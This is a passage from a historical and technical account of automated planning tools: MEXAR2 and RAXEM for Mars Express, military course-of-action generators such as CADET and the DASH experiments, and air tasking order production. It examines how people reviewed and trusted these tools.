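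In a simple version of the network, data enter from the instruments and leave through the radio windows. The pipe leaving a window can carry as much as the radio can send during that window. Another pipe connects each store at one window to the same store at the next, and carries the data that stay on board. Its capacity is the size of the store minus the new data that will arrive before the next window. In the example this is 300 − 100 = 200 Mbit, so 50 of the 250 Mbit have to leave through the first window.

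The problem becomes harder when several stores need the same window:

| | Store A | Store B |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (Mbit) | 300 | 400 |
| Held when the first window opens | 250 | 300 |
| Gained before the second window | 100 | 150 |
| Minimum to send in the first window | 50 | 50 |

This example assumes that the second window is long enough to take all the data left over from the first. If the first window can carry only 80 Mbit, the maximum flow is 780 of the 800 Mbit, and 20 Mbit will be lost however the operators arrange the dumps. To avoid that loss, they need more radio time or less data. If the first window can carry at least 100 Mbit, the maximum flow is 800 Mbit, and the amounts in the pipes give a plan that loses nothing.

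Science data can be split between downlink windows, but the spacecraft has to dump each store of engineering data in one piece. MEXAR2 therefore places the engineering dumps first, by trying arrangements and undoing the ones that fail, and then calculates the flow of science data through the remaining time. If the science data do not fit, it tries another arrangement. The program always returns a plan, even if it has found none that saves all the data, so operators have to look at the predicted losses before using the plan.

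### Robust plans

The flow calculation treats predicted data volumes as exact. For some instruments, the actual volume differed from the prediction by 10% or more because it depended on how well the data compressed. The camera, one of the heaviest users of memory, produced different amounts of data depending on what it was photographing.

Cesta and colleagues call a plan robust if it keeps a specified amount of space free in each store. Suppose the first window in the example can carry 130 Mbit, which is 30 more than the minimum. If store A sends all the extra data, store B will be completely full by the second window. If B's instrument then produces 165 Mbit instead of 150, the spacecraft will overwrite 15 Mbit. MEXAR2's robust mode repeats the flow calculation to lower such peaks. If A sent 63 Mbit and B sent 67, both stores would peak at about 96% full, and either could take 10% more new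 data than predicted.

Robustness in this sense depends on spare radio time. During the main mission, scientists often planned enough observations to use the whole downlink, which left little or no spare time to share out.

### What operators set and inspected

A planning period usually lasted 28 days and could include more than 400 observation requests. Operators loaded these requests and the radio windows into MEXAR2, then adjusted how it planned.

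| Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Starting contents | Account for data left over from the previous plan |
| Priorities | Favour some stores over others |
| Fixed and periodic dumps | Dump a chosen store on a particular day, or every day |
| Minimum duration | Avoid very short dumps |
| Robustness | Spread the dumps so that no store comes too close to full |

Short dumps are a nuisance because each one needs commands, which take time to send to Mars. In one test on 31 days of mission data, the longest daily plan had 57 dump commands. When the developers set thresholds that grouped small batches of data, the longest daily plan had 34, and the program took 22 seconds instead of 209. No data was lost in either run.

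At about 17 commands a day, a plan for those 31 days still contained more than 500. Operators could read the plan dump by dump, with the volume sent and the volume remaining, and a page of statistics showed how much data each store would gain, send, keep and lose. The statistics let operators judge a long plan quickly, though the figures relied on the same predicted volumes as the plan. Another file listed unused radio time, which operators could use to recover data that had failed to reach Earth. ESA also built its own visualisation tool to validate MEXAR2's results, and the developers later added it to the program.

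For a given period, MEXAR2 kept a table of every plan it had calculated, with the settings and results of each. An operator could, for example, run it with and without robustness and compare the losses and the number of commands. With the older tools, operators had been satisfied with a single workable plan. Cesta, Cortellessa and Oddi (2006), in *Software Companion The MEXAR2 Support to Space Mission Planners*, describe the change as a shift from calculating plans to evaluating them.

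This also gave operators evidence to show the scientists. If every plan for the following week lost data from one store, operators could show where the problem was and negotiate a different time for an observation.

### From an unused demonstration to daily use

MEXAR2 followed an earlier prototype called MEXAR. Cesta's group at Italy's Institute of Cognitive Science and Technology delivered MEXAR in May 2002, a year before launch, during a study of the downlink problem for ESA that ran from November 2000 to July 2002. The prototype could solve the problem as the researchers and ESA's staff had defined it, but they had no real spacecraft data, or even a realistic simulation, to test it on. It remained a "nice demo", in the group's words, and the mission did not use it. Rabenau and colleagues add that the operational requirements were incomplete and that descriptions of the interfaces with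 ESA's other software were missing.

Cortellessa, Cesta and colleagues explain in *User Interaction with an Automated Solver* that they designed MEXAR's interface partly to help users trust its algorithms and take a full part in solving the problem. The interface made heavy use of graphics to show how the program represented the spacecraft. Even if this increased trust, operators could not safely plan with software that nobody had tried on the real files.

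At first, Mars Express operators scheduled every data dump by hand. They soon gave this up because of the workload and the "unlimited potential for error". They replaced it with a semi-automatic tool written in Visual Basic. An operator specified how much data each instrument should send in a day, and the tool assigned the dumps to radio windows. But the tool did not account for when the instruments produced the data. An instrument might get a large share of Tuesday's downlink and then fill its data store that night. Operators usually had to change the shares several times before they had a workable plan, and the problem grew as the instruments produced more data.

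By June 2004, six months after Mars Express reached Mars, the planning staff were seriously overloaded. The researchers met them again (at a workshop in Darmstadt, according to Rabenau and colleagues) and proposed to build a version for operations. This time they had real data and regular contact with senior operators, who could explain constraints the mission had added since 2002. They also kept the Visual Basic tool's file formats, so the staff could switch to the new program without rebuilding the rest of their process.

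The operators tested each new version of MEXAR2 and reported the faults they found. The developers fixed the faults quickly, and the operators then used the improved version. After three months the program could handle real planning problems. The team ran it alongside the semi-manual procedure for another three months, and it became the main tool in February 2005.

This joint testing let operators compare the program's plans with plans of a kind they already knew how to judge. They also saw what happened when they reported a fault, which a demonstration could not have shown them. MEXAR2's interface was designed less to persuade them than MEXAR's had been, and mostly to give them convenient access to the program's functions. Usability checks of an early version found too little feedback, missing help and terms that suited the developers better than the operators. The developers fixed the serious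 problems, and the operators were satisfied in a later test and interviews.

The nature of the task probably helped as well. Few people mind which of two downlink windows is used to return an image, provided that it arrives, so a dump plan leaves less to explain or defend than a plan for rover observations. A geologist may object to the hour at which a rover photographs an outcrop, for reasons that are not encoded in the planner.

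### Time saved and data lost

Rabenau and colleagues report that MEXAR2 cut the time needed for a cycle of dump planning by about 50% compared with the previous tool. They credit the clear overview that MEXAR2 and the visualisation tool gave of the whole process. Cesta and colleagues call the figure an estimate, and *MEXAR2 Support to Space Mission Planners*, a short article by Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues, gives it as "up to 50%". ESA's *Artificial intelligence boosts science from Mars* (2008) instead compares MEXAR2 with the "old manual method". None of these accounts gives the hours before and after or describes how anyone timed the work. The estimate may still be about right, since it came from people who did the planning regularly. The short article also reports that the old procedure often forced staff to work overtime and that MEXAR2 ended this.

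Cesta and colleagues tested MEXAR2 on four periods of 14 to 31 days from the first half of 2005, and its plans were predicted to lose no data in any of them. The predictions were based on expected data volumes, so they show that the program could find a plan that avoided overwriting data when the forecasts were right, but not how much data was actually lost on the spacecraft. The developers also gave no results for the older tool on the same periods. Two of the periods were fairly easy, with instruments producing only about a fifth of the data the radio could transmit. In the hardest period, they produced 80% of what it could transmit.

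Fred Jansen, the mission manager, said in 2008 that MEXAR2 had "largely eliminated" the loss of stored data in operation. Alessandro Donati, who headed ESA's office for new mission technologies, recalled that the old method had never completely prevented occasional losses. ESA published no counts with these statements, but both men were in a position to know, and a program that took account of when data arrived should have done better than one that did not. Some of the improvement may also have come from scientists moving observations after an early warning.

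Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues (2007), in *MEXAR2*, go further and say the tool significantly increased the data returned over the whole mission. MEXAR2's share of the increase is hard to determine. The mission was originally designed to return 500 Mbit of science data a day, and by 2006 the spacecraft was already sending several times as much, but Rabenau and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to additional ground stations.

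### Known gaps in the model

Operators knew the predicted volumes could be wrong and didn't rely on the robust mode alone. They refined the plan every day or two, and when the spacecraft had stored more data than expected, they calculated a new one. Sometimes they had to do this very quickly, before the next transmission of commands, so MEXAR2's speed protected against errors in its own forecasts.

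ESA's standard request form had room for only one store per instrument, so a request for a camera observation did not mention the data that would go into the camera's second store. MEXAR2 could not have planned for those data from the requests alone. The developers added a setting that linked two stores, so that the program created an entry for the camera's second store whenever the first gained data. This worked because the operators knew about the second store and could describe how it behaved.

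### RAXEM and the uplink

After MEXAR2, the same group worked with ESA on the opposite problem, getting commands to the spacecraft on time. They called the program RAXEM, for "reverse of MEXAR". Mars Express needed about 1,000 commands a day and could store only 3,000, so the operators had to keep sending more. They sent the commands in more than fifty files a week. Each file had to arrive complete before its first command was due, because a partial file might leave the spacecraft pointing away from Earth with no further instructions.

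Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues, in *Continuous Plan Management Support for Space Missions*, explain that RAXEM handles files in the order in which their first commands are due. It looks for a window to send each file and, where possible, a backup at a different ground station. It can also combine files to save time. If a signal takes 10 minutes each way, sending three files separately and waiting for each confirmation takes an hour of signal travel time, while sending them together takes 20 minutes. When the windows are too short, the program drops a backup or uses a quicker, less complete confirmation.

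The operators started using RAXEM in late summer 2007, and the paper, which some of them helped write, estimates that it saved four to six hours of work a week. Most of the remaining effort went into checking the program's plan. If a file changed late, the operators usually rechecked only the parts of the plan that differed from the version they had already reviewed. They reported that since they started using RAXEM, nobody had missed a file or sent one twice through human error. Such mistakes had occasionally happened when people filled in forms by hand, because many files had long, similar names. The experienced engineers had doubted that software could improve on their work, but within a year none of them still used the option to plan by hand.

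Its successor, RAXEM 2, also produced the instruction forms for the staff who transmitted the commands. *Deploying RAXEM 2* (Bernardi, Cesta and Cortellessa) reports that the operators again ran the old and new programs side by side before switching in March 2009. They said the new version cut the work from about five hours to less than one.

One of the developers' tests shows how an operator could still improve a plan. Six files all had to go through the first available window. RAXEM 2 planned three with full confirmation and two with the quicker kind, which left no room for the sixth. It did not go back and switch the first three to the quicker confirmation, but when the user told it to do so, all six fitted.

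Operators could also override the program's choice of window. RAXEM 2 checked each change, recorded who had made it and warned the operator of possible problems. In some cases, these warnings kept an operator's mistake from making a transmission fail.

### Later use of the two programs

The Italian institute agreed to maintain both programs until the end of 2012, according to *TOOLS2*, ISTC-CNR's page on the project. By then the uplink problem had changed, because faults in the spacecraft's memory in 2011 had made its main command store unreliable. The mission moved to a reserve store with room for only 117 commands. *Mars Express* (Cardesin-Moinelo, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team now sends about 100 files a week, each containing one complete activity. The spacecraft keeps the files in its general memory and copies the commands for each activity into the small store a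 few seconds before they are due. ESA's *Mars Express resumes full science operations* explains that the last command in each sequence authorises all the others, so the spacecraft cannot carry out an incomplete sequence.

RAXEM had been built to keep the large store full and to prevent incomplete files from causing harm. The new arrangement did not rely on that store and handled incomplete files on board. The team changed its planning software to produce and manage the new files, and planning now takes about half as long.

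The downlink problem remained much the same. Cardesin-Moinelo and colleagues report that the team still sets the order of the data dumps with the AI system that Cesta's group described in 2007. The spacecraft now sends an average of 1.7 Gbit of science data a day, using about eight hours of ground station time. Staff at the control centre make the dump plan while they check each four-week observation plan, which the mission prepares about three months ahead. They look for onboard data stores that would overflow and shorten unneeded ground station passes. The team freezes the observation plan only after this check and another by the specialists who control where the spacecraft points.

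## Generating and choosing military courses of action

The operators of Mars Express could calculate whether a downlink plan would let the spacecraft overwrite data before sending them. An army staff cannot test a plan of attack this way, because the outcome depends partly on an enemy who is trying to make the plan fail. The staff therefore prepares several courses of action (COAs), which are alternative ways to carry out the mission, and the commander chooses between them. Since the 1990s, researchers have built software to propose COAs and work out their details.

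### From the commander's intent to a decision

The US Army teaches its officers a fixed procedure for generating and choosing courses of action (COAs), called the Military Decision Making Process. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes how a brigade, a force of several thousand soldiers, carries it out. The commander states the intent of the operation, its general concept and the situation it should bring about. Four or five officers then turn this into COAs. Each COA consists of a sketch of units and movements and a written statement of the purposes, which a sketch can't show.

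The usual minimum is three courses of action (COAs), according to *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016), which describes work from around 2002. The COAs should differ in substance, for example in which unit makes the main attack or what terrain it crosses.

The staff then wargames each COA by working through it step by step against the enemy's most likely or most dangerous response. The officers give tasks to units, choose routes, and estimate losses and supplies, typically over two to eight hours. They record the result in a synchronization matrix, a table with a column for each period and a row for each function, such as manoeuvre, intelligence or logistics. The staff wants to know whether the COA is feasible and when units will have to act together, and does not expect the battle to follow the matrix exactly.

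After the wargames, the staff compares the COAs and recommends one. The commander's decision is the main approval step, and the staff writes detailed orders only after it. In Kott and colleagues' account, the commander usually supplies the original sketches too, and so approves a developed version of a familiar idea.

The comparison depends heavily on what the staff assumes about the enemy. Suppose a brigade has to cross a river that has a bridge and a ford, and the staff estimates the share of its strength that it would lose:

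| | Enemy defends the bridge | Enemy defends the ford |
|---|---|---|
| COA A: cross at the ford | 5% | 25% |
| COA B: cross at both | 12% | 14% |

If the enemy will probably defend the bridge, A does better in a wargame against the most likely response, and B does better against the most dangerous one. If *p* is the probability that the enemy defends the ford, the expected loss is 5 + 20*p* for A and 12 + 2*p* for B, so A is better when *p* is below about 39%. But *p* depends on what the enemy expects the brigade to do, unlike the chance that a telescope fails to find its guide star. An enemy who guesses that the brigade prefers the ford will defend the ford, so officers worry about software that makes plans predictable, even if each plan looks good by itself.

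### Vague goals and estimated losses

Military goals are also harder to state precisely than a request for a spectrometer reading. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) describes this problem in the development of CADET, a program that expands a sketch of a course of action into a detailed plan. A commander might want two attacks to start at the same time, but the start of an attack could mean the moment the unit sets off, enters the target area or first fires on the enemy. Two units that set off together may make contact an hour apart. Commanders usually cared most about first contact, so the developers gave each type of task an "anchor point", the moment that counts as its start. Officers from another country's army might have chosen different anchor points.

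Even a clear goal leaves the staff to predict how the fighting will go. CADET calculated losses with equations adapted from the work of T. N. Dupuy. In simplified form, the attacker's personnel losses were proportional to

(*D* × *t* × *d* / *A*)^0.41

where *A* and *D* are the strengths of the attacker and defender, *t* describes the terrain and *d* the defender's posture. Doubling the defender's strength therefore raises the attacker's losses by about a third, since 2^0.41 is 1.33.

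Dupuy's original equations gave results that officers did not expect, so CADET's developers convened panels of serving and retired officers and changed the equations and coefficients to match the officers' judgement. The revised equations made CADET's estimates quick and consistent, but checking a plan with them only tested it against professional opinion. Rover engineers could compare a forecast of battery charge with the next day's reading, but a military staff may never fight the battle it planned, so it may have no result to compare with the estimates.

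Some parts of a military plan allow firmer checks. The Information Sciences Institute's *Constable* describes a program that tests a plan against rules its users can edit. In a demonstration, the moonlight at the place where small boats were to be released had a value of 0.737, above the permitted 0.3, and the program outlined the figure in red. The user could raise the limit to 0.8, which turned the figure green, or allow the higher limit only in strong wind. Nobody disputed the moonlight calculation, but a reviewer who saw only the green figure would not know that somebody had just relaxed the rule.

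### DART, Fox-GA and Weasel

One of the earliest tools used in wartime, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), dealt with transport, where calculation is more reliable. US planners used it in 1990 and 1991, while the United States was moving forces to Saudi Arabia for the Gulf War. A deployment plan lists what has to move, from where, and by what date. DART let planners edit this list and simulate the movement with the available ships and aircraft. If a unit was going to arrive late, they could change the plan and rerun the simulation. DART did not address how the force would fight after it arrived.

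Fox-GA, by Caroline Hayes and Jerry Schlabach, addressed that question by generating COAs with a genetic algorithm, the type of search that Sponsler had tried on Hubble's schedules. The program scored candidate COAs in quick, rough simulated battles, then combined and altered the better ones to produce new candidates. A search of this kind tends to end with many near copies of one good plan, which give a commander little choice, so Fox-GA was also designed to keep the candidates varied.

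Weasel, which Hayes, Larson and Ravinder presented at the 2005 workshop whose papers Ferguson and colleagues edited, used constraints to generate varied enemy COAs. In the river example, a staff that considered only an enemy defence of the bridge would choose COA A without noticing the risk of a 25% loss. A program that also proposed a defence of the ford would reveal that risk, though the officers would still have to judge how likely that defence was.

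A varied set of options and a good score in a rough simulation do not show that a particular course of action would work in detail. DARPA, the US defence research agency, therefore had Fox-GA connected to CADET so that Fox-GA could propose an outline and CADET could fill in the details.

### How CADET expanded a sketch

The officer gave CADET an electronic version of the sketch and statement, usually with 2 to 20 high-level tasks. The program turned these into a plan of up to 500 detailed actions in about 20 seconds on a laptop. The officer then reviewed the plan and either edited it directly or changed the sketch and reran the program. Reaching a satisfactory plan typically took 5 to 30 minutes.

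CADET expanded the plan by about 10 to 20 activities at a time. It started with the most urgent or tightly constrained task, broke it into smaller ones, found units and routes for them, and estimated their timing, losses and use of supplies. It used these results when it expanded the next task.

The program handled the enemy in the same way. When one unit moves forward through the lines of another, for example, both are exposed to artillery. CADET looked for enemy guns within range and, if it found any, added an attack by them to the plan. It then looked for friendly units that could locate the guns and fire back, and reserved them to do so. It stopped after the action, the reaction and the counteraction, because further steps added much detail about events that might never happen.

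This method did not compare all the enemy's possible replies. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that CADET might assume a reaction that would leave the enemy badly exposed. A competent enemy would avoid that reaction, and much of the plan would then be wrong. To catch this, a reviewer had to question the assumed reaction, since the timings and allocations that followed from it could all be consistent.

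Unlike MAPGEN, which never let its timing network become inconsistent, CADET finished a plan even when it could not satisfy a constraint, and highlighted the problem. The developers found that officers could often resolve or accept such problems using knowledge the program lacked. For example, a commander might accept an unfavourable ratio of forces in one place to win somewhere else. Kott and colleagues add that when both sides are making every effort to win, the solution often lies at the edge of what the constraints allow.

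Officers could make CADET pause after each small expansion to correct the plan themselves, much as the TAPs did with MAPGEN. The officers typically did this only a few times. Once they trusted the program, they had it produce the whole plan at once, which the TAPs rarely did.

### Blind grading of CADET's plans

Kott and colleagues tested CADET with five scenarios from past Army exercises, all attacks by a brigade. For each scenario, they had the original sketch and the matrix that a staff had produced from it by hand. They gave CADET the same sketch, and a retired Army officer edited the matrix it produced, changing or deleting no more than 2 to 3% of the entries.

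To hide where the plans came from, the researchers prepared each one in two styles. They tidied a copy of every staff-made matrix to look machine-made, and added spelling errors and inconsistent abbreviations to a copy of every CADET matrix. This made 20 packages. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four packages from different scenarios without knowing whether staff or CADET had produced them. They gave one grade from 1 to 10 for correctness and feasibility and another for completeness, and compared the plan with typical Army work. The instructions described a 5 as typical quality.

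| | CADET with light editing | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Mean grade | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Mean grade in original style | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Scenarios won (one drawn) | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated labour per plan | 0.4 person-hours | 16 person-hours |

The difference between 4.2 and 4.4 was not statistically significant. The judges disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of about 2 points, and gave only 36 reviews in total. If the reviews were independent and split evenly between the two kinds of plan, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.3 points. The test therefore rules out a very large gap in quality but not a moderate one. Both averages were below the grade for typical work.

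The saving in labour is more convincing, though approximate. Nobody had recorded how long the original staffs took, so the researchers relied on estimates from people who knew similar exercises. They also left out the time to enter the sketch, reasoning that a modern headquarters would receive it digitally. Their figures imply that CADET cut the work by a factor of 40, and even half that would be a large saving.

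The grading compared ways of filling in a COA that a person had already devised. It did not test whether software could choose a good COA, and nobody tried the plans against an opponent. Some judges also disliked the size of CADET's matrices. They seemed to assume that a human staff had wasted time on unnecessary detail.

### What officers did with the plans

Rasch and colleagues had meanwhile studied officers using CADET themselves, in an experiment at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. CADET was part of ICCES, a set of tools that also included programs for drawing the sketch and writing the statement. Eight majors and lieutenant colonels spent four hours learning the system and then split into two groups of four with roughly equal skills. On the second day, one group planned by hand and the other used ICCES. On the third day, they swapped methods and worked on a similar scenario. Each time, both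 groups had to produce three COAs and a synchronization matrix for the one they thought best.

The two methods produced plans with similar estimated losses and mission times. ICCES saved little time in drawing the sketch but could save several hours in the later detailed analysis. Rasch and colleagues did not claim statistical validity for a test with two groups over two days. They also noted that the groups may have worked better together by the third day, and that one group had to remember its training for an extra day.

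The officers changed only 10 to 15% of the entries in the generated matrix, which Rasch and colleagues took as a sign that they agreed with the rest. But the officers also had difficulty understanding the matrix, despite its familiar format, and it was so detailed that they struggled to navigate it. They may have left some entries alone because they had not examined them properly, which would be a form of automation bias. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations because nobody planted errors in the plan to see whether the officers would find them.

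Rasch and colleagues suggest that a synchronization matrix is useful shorthand for the people who made the plan but does not explain it well to others. Officers who have argued over a wargame for four hours can look at a cell that reads "shift fires" and remember why, but officers who receive 500 such entries from a program have no discussion to remember. Rasch and colleagues concluded that the system should also show the plan as an animation. The officers wanted to edit the matrix and have the sketch and statement update to match, which the system could not do.

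The experiment was also meant to address the fear that software would encourage planning by the book. Rasch and colleagues saw no sign of this, which is unsurprising because the officers had drawn the courses of action freely themselves. The experiment did not test whether an enemy would have found the plans easier to predict.

### Options from language models

Fox-GA and CADET relied on rules and simulations that specialists had to write. *COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) describes a system that instead gives a large language model excerpts from military doctrine along with the mission information, which can include images. The model produces initial COAs within seconds, and the commander can ask for changes before approving one. Goecks, of the Army Research Laboratory, tested the system in a version of the video game StarCraft II adapted to military use and compared it with an expert human and with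 programs trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Testing in a game shows what happens when an opponent responds, which CADET's judges could not see, but the results depend on the game's rules of movement and combat.

Army officers have also begun to use AI as the opponent in wargames. The U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* describes student officers meeting in November 2025 to validate enemy reactions that an AI had produced. In a wargame described in Small Wars Journal, officers held checks of 60 to 90 seconds during turns of 15 to 25 minutes. They questioned the AI about its results and used tables of missile effects to correct its loss estimates when these were too optimistic. They could catch this error because they had separate figures to compare with the AI's, but such short checks would hardly be enough to examine the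 reasoning behind a whole turn.

### The DASH experiments

The most striking figures for speed come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which bring software developers and military operators together to build and test planning tools. The first sprint took place in April 2025. In the second, that summer, six companies and one military team had two weeks to develop software that matched weapons to targets. Matching weapons to targets is a smaller task than planning a brigade's attack, although officials also called the results courses of action.

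The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that AI software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The release describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance".

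Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who took part, was more cautious in an interview for The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes, but said the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". It might, for example, propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy skies. His account is consistent with the release if the human teams made mistakes at a similar rate. The cloud example fits a 2005 warning by Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens that designers may overlook a specialised condition until they see a plan that violates it.

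The number of options also changes the reviewer's job. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, an officer would need 50 minutes to review those 300, about three times as long as the operators took to devise their own. In practice, the staff would have to let software narrow the list, and would then depend on the software's criteria.

The third experiment, in autumn 2025, was closer to full COA planning. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain faced problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives these results:

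| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce COAs | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| "Viable and tactically valid" COAs | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

Henley neither defines "viable" and "tactically valid" nor identifies the judges. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the Air Force evaluated the COAs. It is unclear whether the evaluators knew which COAs were machine-made. Kott and colleagues had withheld this information from their evaluators more than 20 years earlier. The table also compares the best of several tools with people's typical performance, and Henley gives no scores for the other tools.

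Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, explained to Breaking Defense why people did so badly. The organisers had deliberately given them unfamiliar problems and an hour to solve them, under constant pressure. Most had trained for air operations, and one was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had to remember about 20 pages of briefing documents, while the software could consult all of it at any time. The company with the best tool had reworked the spreadsheets and text so that its program could use them. The result is good evidence that well-prepared software can beat people at absorbing new information quickly. It is weaker evidence that software would beat an experienced staff with several hours to work and a commander to question the result.

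The 97% figure also leaves out much of the problem Claude described. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could therefore score well in this experiment and still propose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

A staff would still need to check the options even if 97% were valid. If each option independently has a 3% chance of being invalid, a set of ten has a 26% chance of containing at least one invalid option. This would be much better than a 48% validity rate, but the staff would have to find an occasional fault among plans that nearly all looked sound. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the software's COAs as "about 80% solutions" and used them as a starting point.

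Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing COAs was only one of 13 steps in making a plan that a force could carry out. The Air Force continued the work in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in a related experiment, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covers another DASH experiment that September.

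### A brigade that kept the choice to its staff

Colonel Ryan Bell's brigade of the 101st Airborne Division decided to use AI for almost everything except devising courses of action. The brigade spent a year adapting language models to military doctrine, gave each staff section its own assistant, and used the assistants in April 2026 in an exercise against a live opposing force at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Bell explains in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that the models did not really understand three-dimensional space, so skilled officers developed the courses of action themselves.

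This does not contradict the DASH results. The DASH developers built tools to calculate routes, fuel and timing for particular problems from structured data, while Bell's staff had general language models that could draw on doctrine. Other models might have done better.

The brigade used AI to analyse the mission and prepare orders, and could send its battalions a first warning of an operation within half an hour of receiving orders from higher command. Bell said this gave the staff more time for wargaming. For one defensive action, the battalions had their orders 72 hours ahead, early enough to build all their planned obstacles, rehearse, and then add more obstacles. The defence held against three simulated chemical attacks and an attempt to breach it with robots.

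## Air tasking orders and the review of thousands of flights

Once a commander has chosen a course of action, an air staff turns it into individual flights in the air tasking order (ATO), which normally covers 24 hours. For each mission, the order lists the unit, the number and type of aircraft, the call sign, the target or task, the weapons, the time over the target and the tanker that will refuel the aircraft. Two documents accompany it. The airspace control order sets aside routes and zones to keep aircraft and air defences out of each other's way, and the special instructions cover matters such as how aircraft identify themselves and when crews may open fire.

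The air tasking order in a large campaign may list more than 2,000 flights a day, too many for a commander to question each one like the arrows on a sketch of a brigade's attack. The staff therefore approves the order piece by piece while making it.

### Six stages in three days

*JP 3-30*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for joint air operations, divides the work into six stages and describes a 72-hour cycle as fairly standard. Each day needs its own order, so the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign, works on several at once. In the doctrine's timetable, the staff each day assess yesterday's flights, direct today's, send out tomorrow's order, settle the target list for the day after tomorrow, and write guidance for the day after that.

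| Stage | What people approve | Form on the page or screen |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | The joint force commander decides how to divide the air effort, and the air component commander approves a daily directive | Written tasks in order of priority |
| Target development | The joint force commander or a delegate approves the target list | A ranked list with a cut line |
| Weapons and allocation | The air component commander normally approves the master air attack plan | Usually a graphic, shown at a briefing |
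| Order production | Airspace managers approve the airspace control order, and the production team checks the ATO | Database entries, sent out as a long formatted message |
| Execution | The chief of combat operations approves changes | Amendments to the published order |
| Assessment | Nothing, but staff recommend changes to later orders | Mission reports and damage estimates |

The joint force commander leads the whole force, and the air component commander directs its air operations. At the start of the cycle, they decide how much of the air effort should go to each purpose, such as attacking air defences or supporting ground troops. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* recommends approximate weights, because nobody can measure the effects of air attacks precisely enough to justify exact ones.

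The army, navy and other components then nominate targets. A targeting team screens and ranks them and draws a cut line below the last one that the available aircraft will probably reach. Requests again exceed capacity, so the components' liaison officers must be ready to defend their nominations, much as scientists did in the rover meetings. Air Force doctrine recommends that the joint force commander delegate approval of the list to the air component commander, whose staff has the targeting expertise. The drawback is that the officer who approves the list then also commands the people who drafted it.

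For each approved target, specialists recommend an aimpoint, a weapon and a fuse, and estimate the chance of success and the danger to civilians. Planners use these recommendations and estimates, along with the aircraft, tankers and escorts available, to make the master air attack plan. At this stage a senior officer can still see the whole day's flying at once. After approval, the production team merges the plan with transport flights and other components' missions and converts it into the air tasking order.

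Approval continues after take-off. *AFMAN13-1AOCV3* (2024), the U.S. Air Force's manual for air operations centres, has the chief of combat operations approve changes to the order, guided mainly by events in the battle and the commanders' intentions. Some aircraft appear in the order only so that others know where they are. The centre needs permission from their own commander or the joint force commander to redirect them.

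### The Gulf War orders

The air campaign against Iraq began on 17 January 1991, and the coalition averaged 2,500 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) a day over the first ten days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Each day's air tasking order was several hundred pages long and overwhelmed the communications equipment of the Marine and Navy units that needed it. The aircraft carriers could not receive it electronically from the Air Force's system, so aircraft flew copies out to them.

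The order worked despite its bulk. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* credits it, along with the pilots' skill, with keeping the traffic of many air forces running smoothly over Iraq and Kuwait. Lieutenant General Charles Horner was in charge of the air component, air defence and airspace control at once, so a single order could cover everyone. The magazine reports that this greatly reduced the risk of coalition forces attacking each other.

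The single order also gave Horner's staff control over whose targets came first. The Marines repeatedly nominated the headquarters of Iraq's III Corps, which faced them across the border, but the staff never accepted it as a "strategic" target. Several days into the war, the Marines attacked it with sorties they had held back from the joint plan. Checking the finished order for errors would not have revealed this disagreement, because leaving out the headquarters broke no rule.

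Late changes were a constant problem. Bad weather, new intelligence and the hunt for mobile Scud missile launchers made parts of an order obsolete before anybody flew it, and planners in Riyadh often telephoned new targets directly to the units. A squadron could readily catch some errors in its own part of the order, such as a weapon it did not have or a take-off time it could not meet. But it was unlikely to see how a change would affect another squadron, especially if the paper order had not yet arrived.

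### CTAPS, TBMCS and the Kessel Run tools

During the 1990s the Air Force introduced the Contingency Theater Automated Planning System (CTAPS), which put planning programs on networked workstations. The Theater Battle Management Core Systems (TBMCS) began replacing it in 2000. These systems took over much of the clerical work. They kept databases of units, aircraft and targets, carried information from one planning step to the next, and assembled and sent the order. People still set priorities, chose among targets and decided which missions should support one another.

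Those connections were hard to see in text. Moitra, Montanaro and colleagues describe a graphical alternative, developed at General Electric, in *New Graphical Techniques for Strategic and Tactical Planning*. Each sortie appeared as a box on a timeline, and the box turned redder as the planned time over the target approached the end of its permitted window. A line joined two sorties only when the plan violated a required order between them. If a flight segment required an aircraft to exceed its maximum speed, the program highlighted the segment, and the planner could drag it to a new time or place.

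In one example, a fighter bombs a radar site while another flies past on its way to a bridge. The second fighter must stay outside the radar's range until the first has destroyed it. If the first is ten minutes late, each flight may still be valid on its own, but the second could fly into range of a working radar. Software can warn the planner of this only if someone has entered the second flight's dependence on the first.

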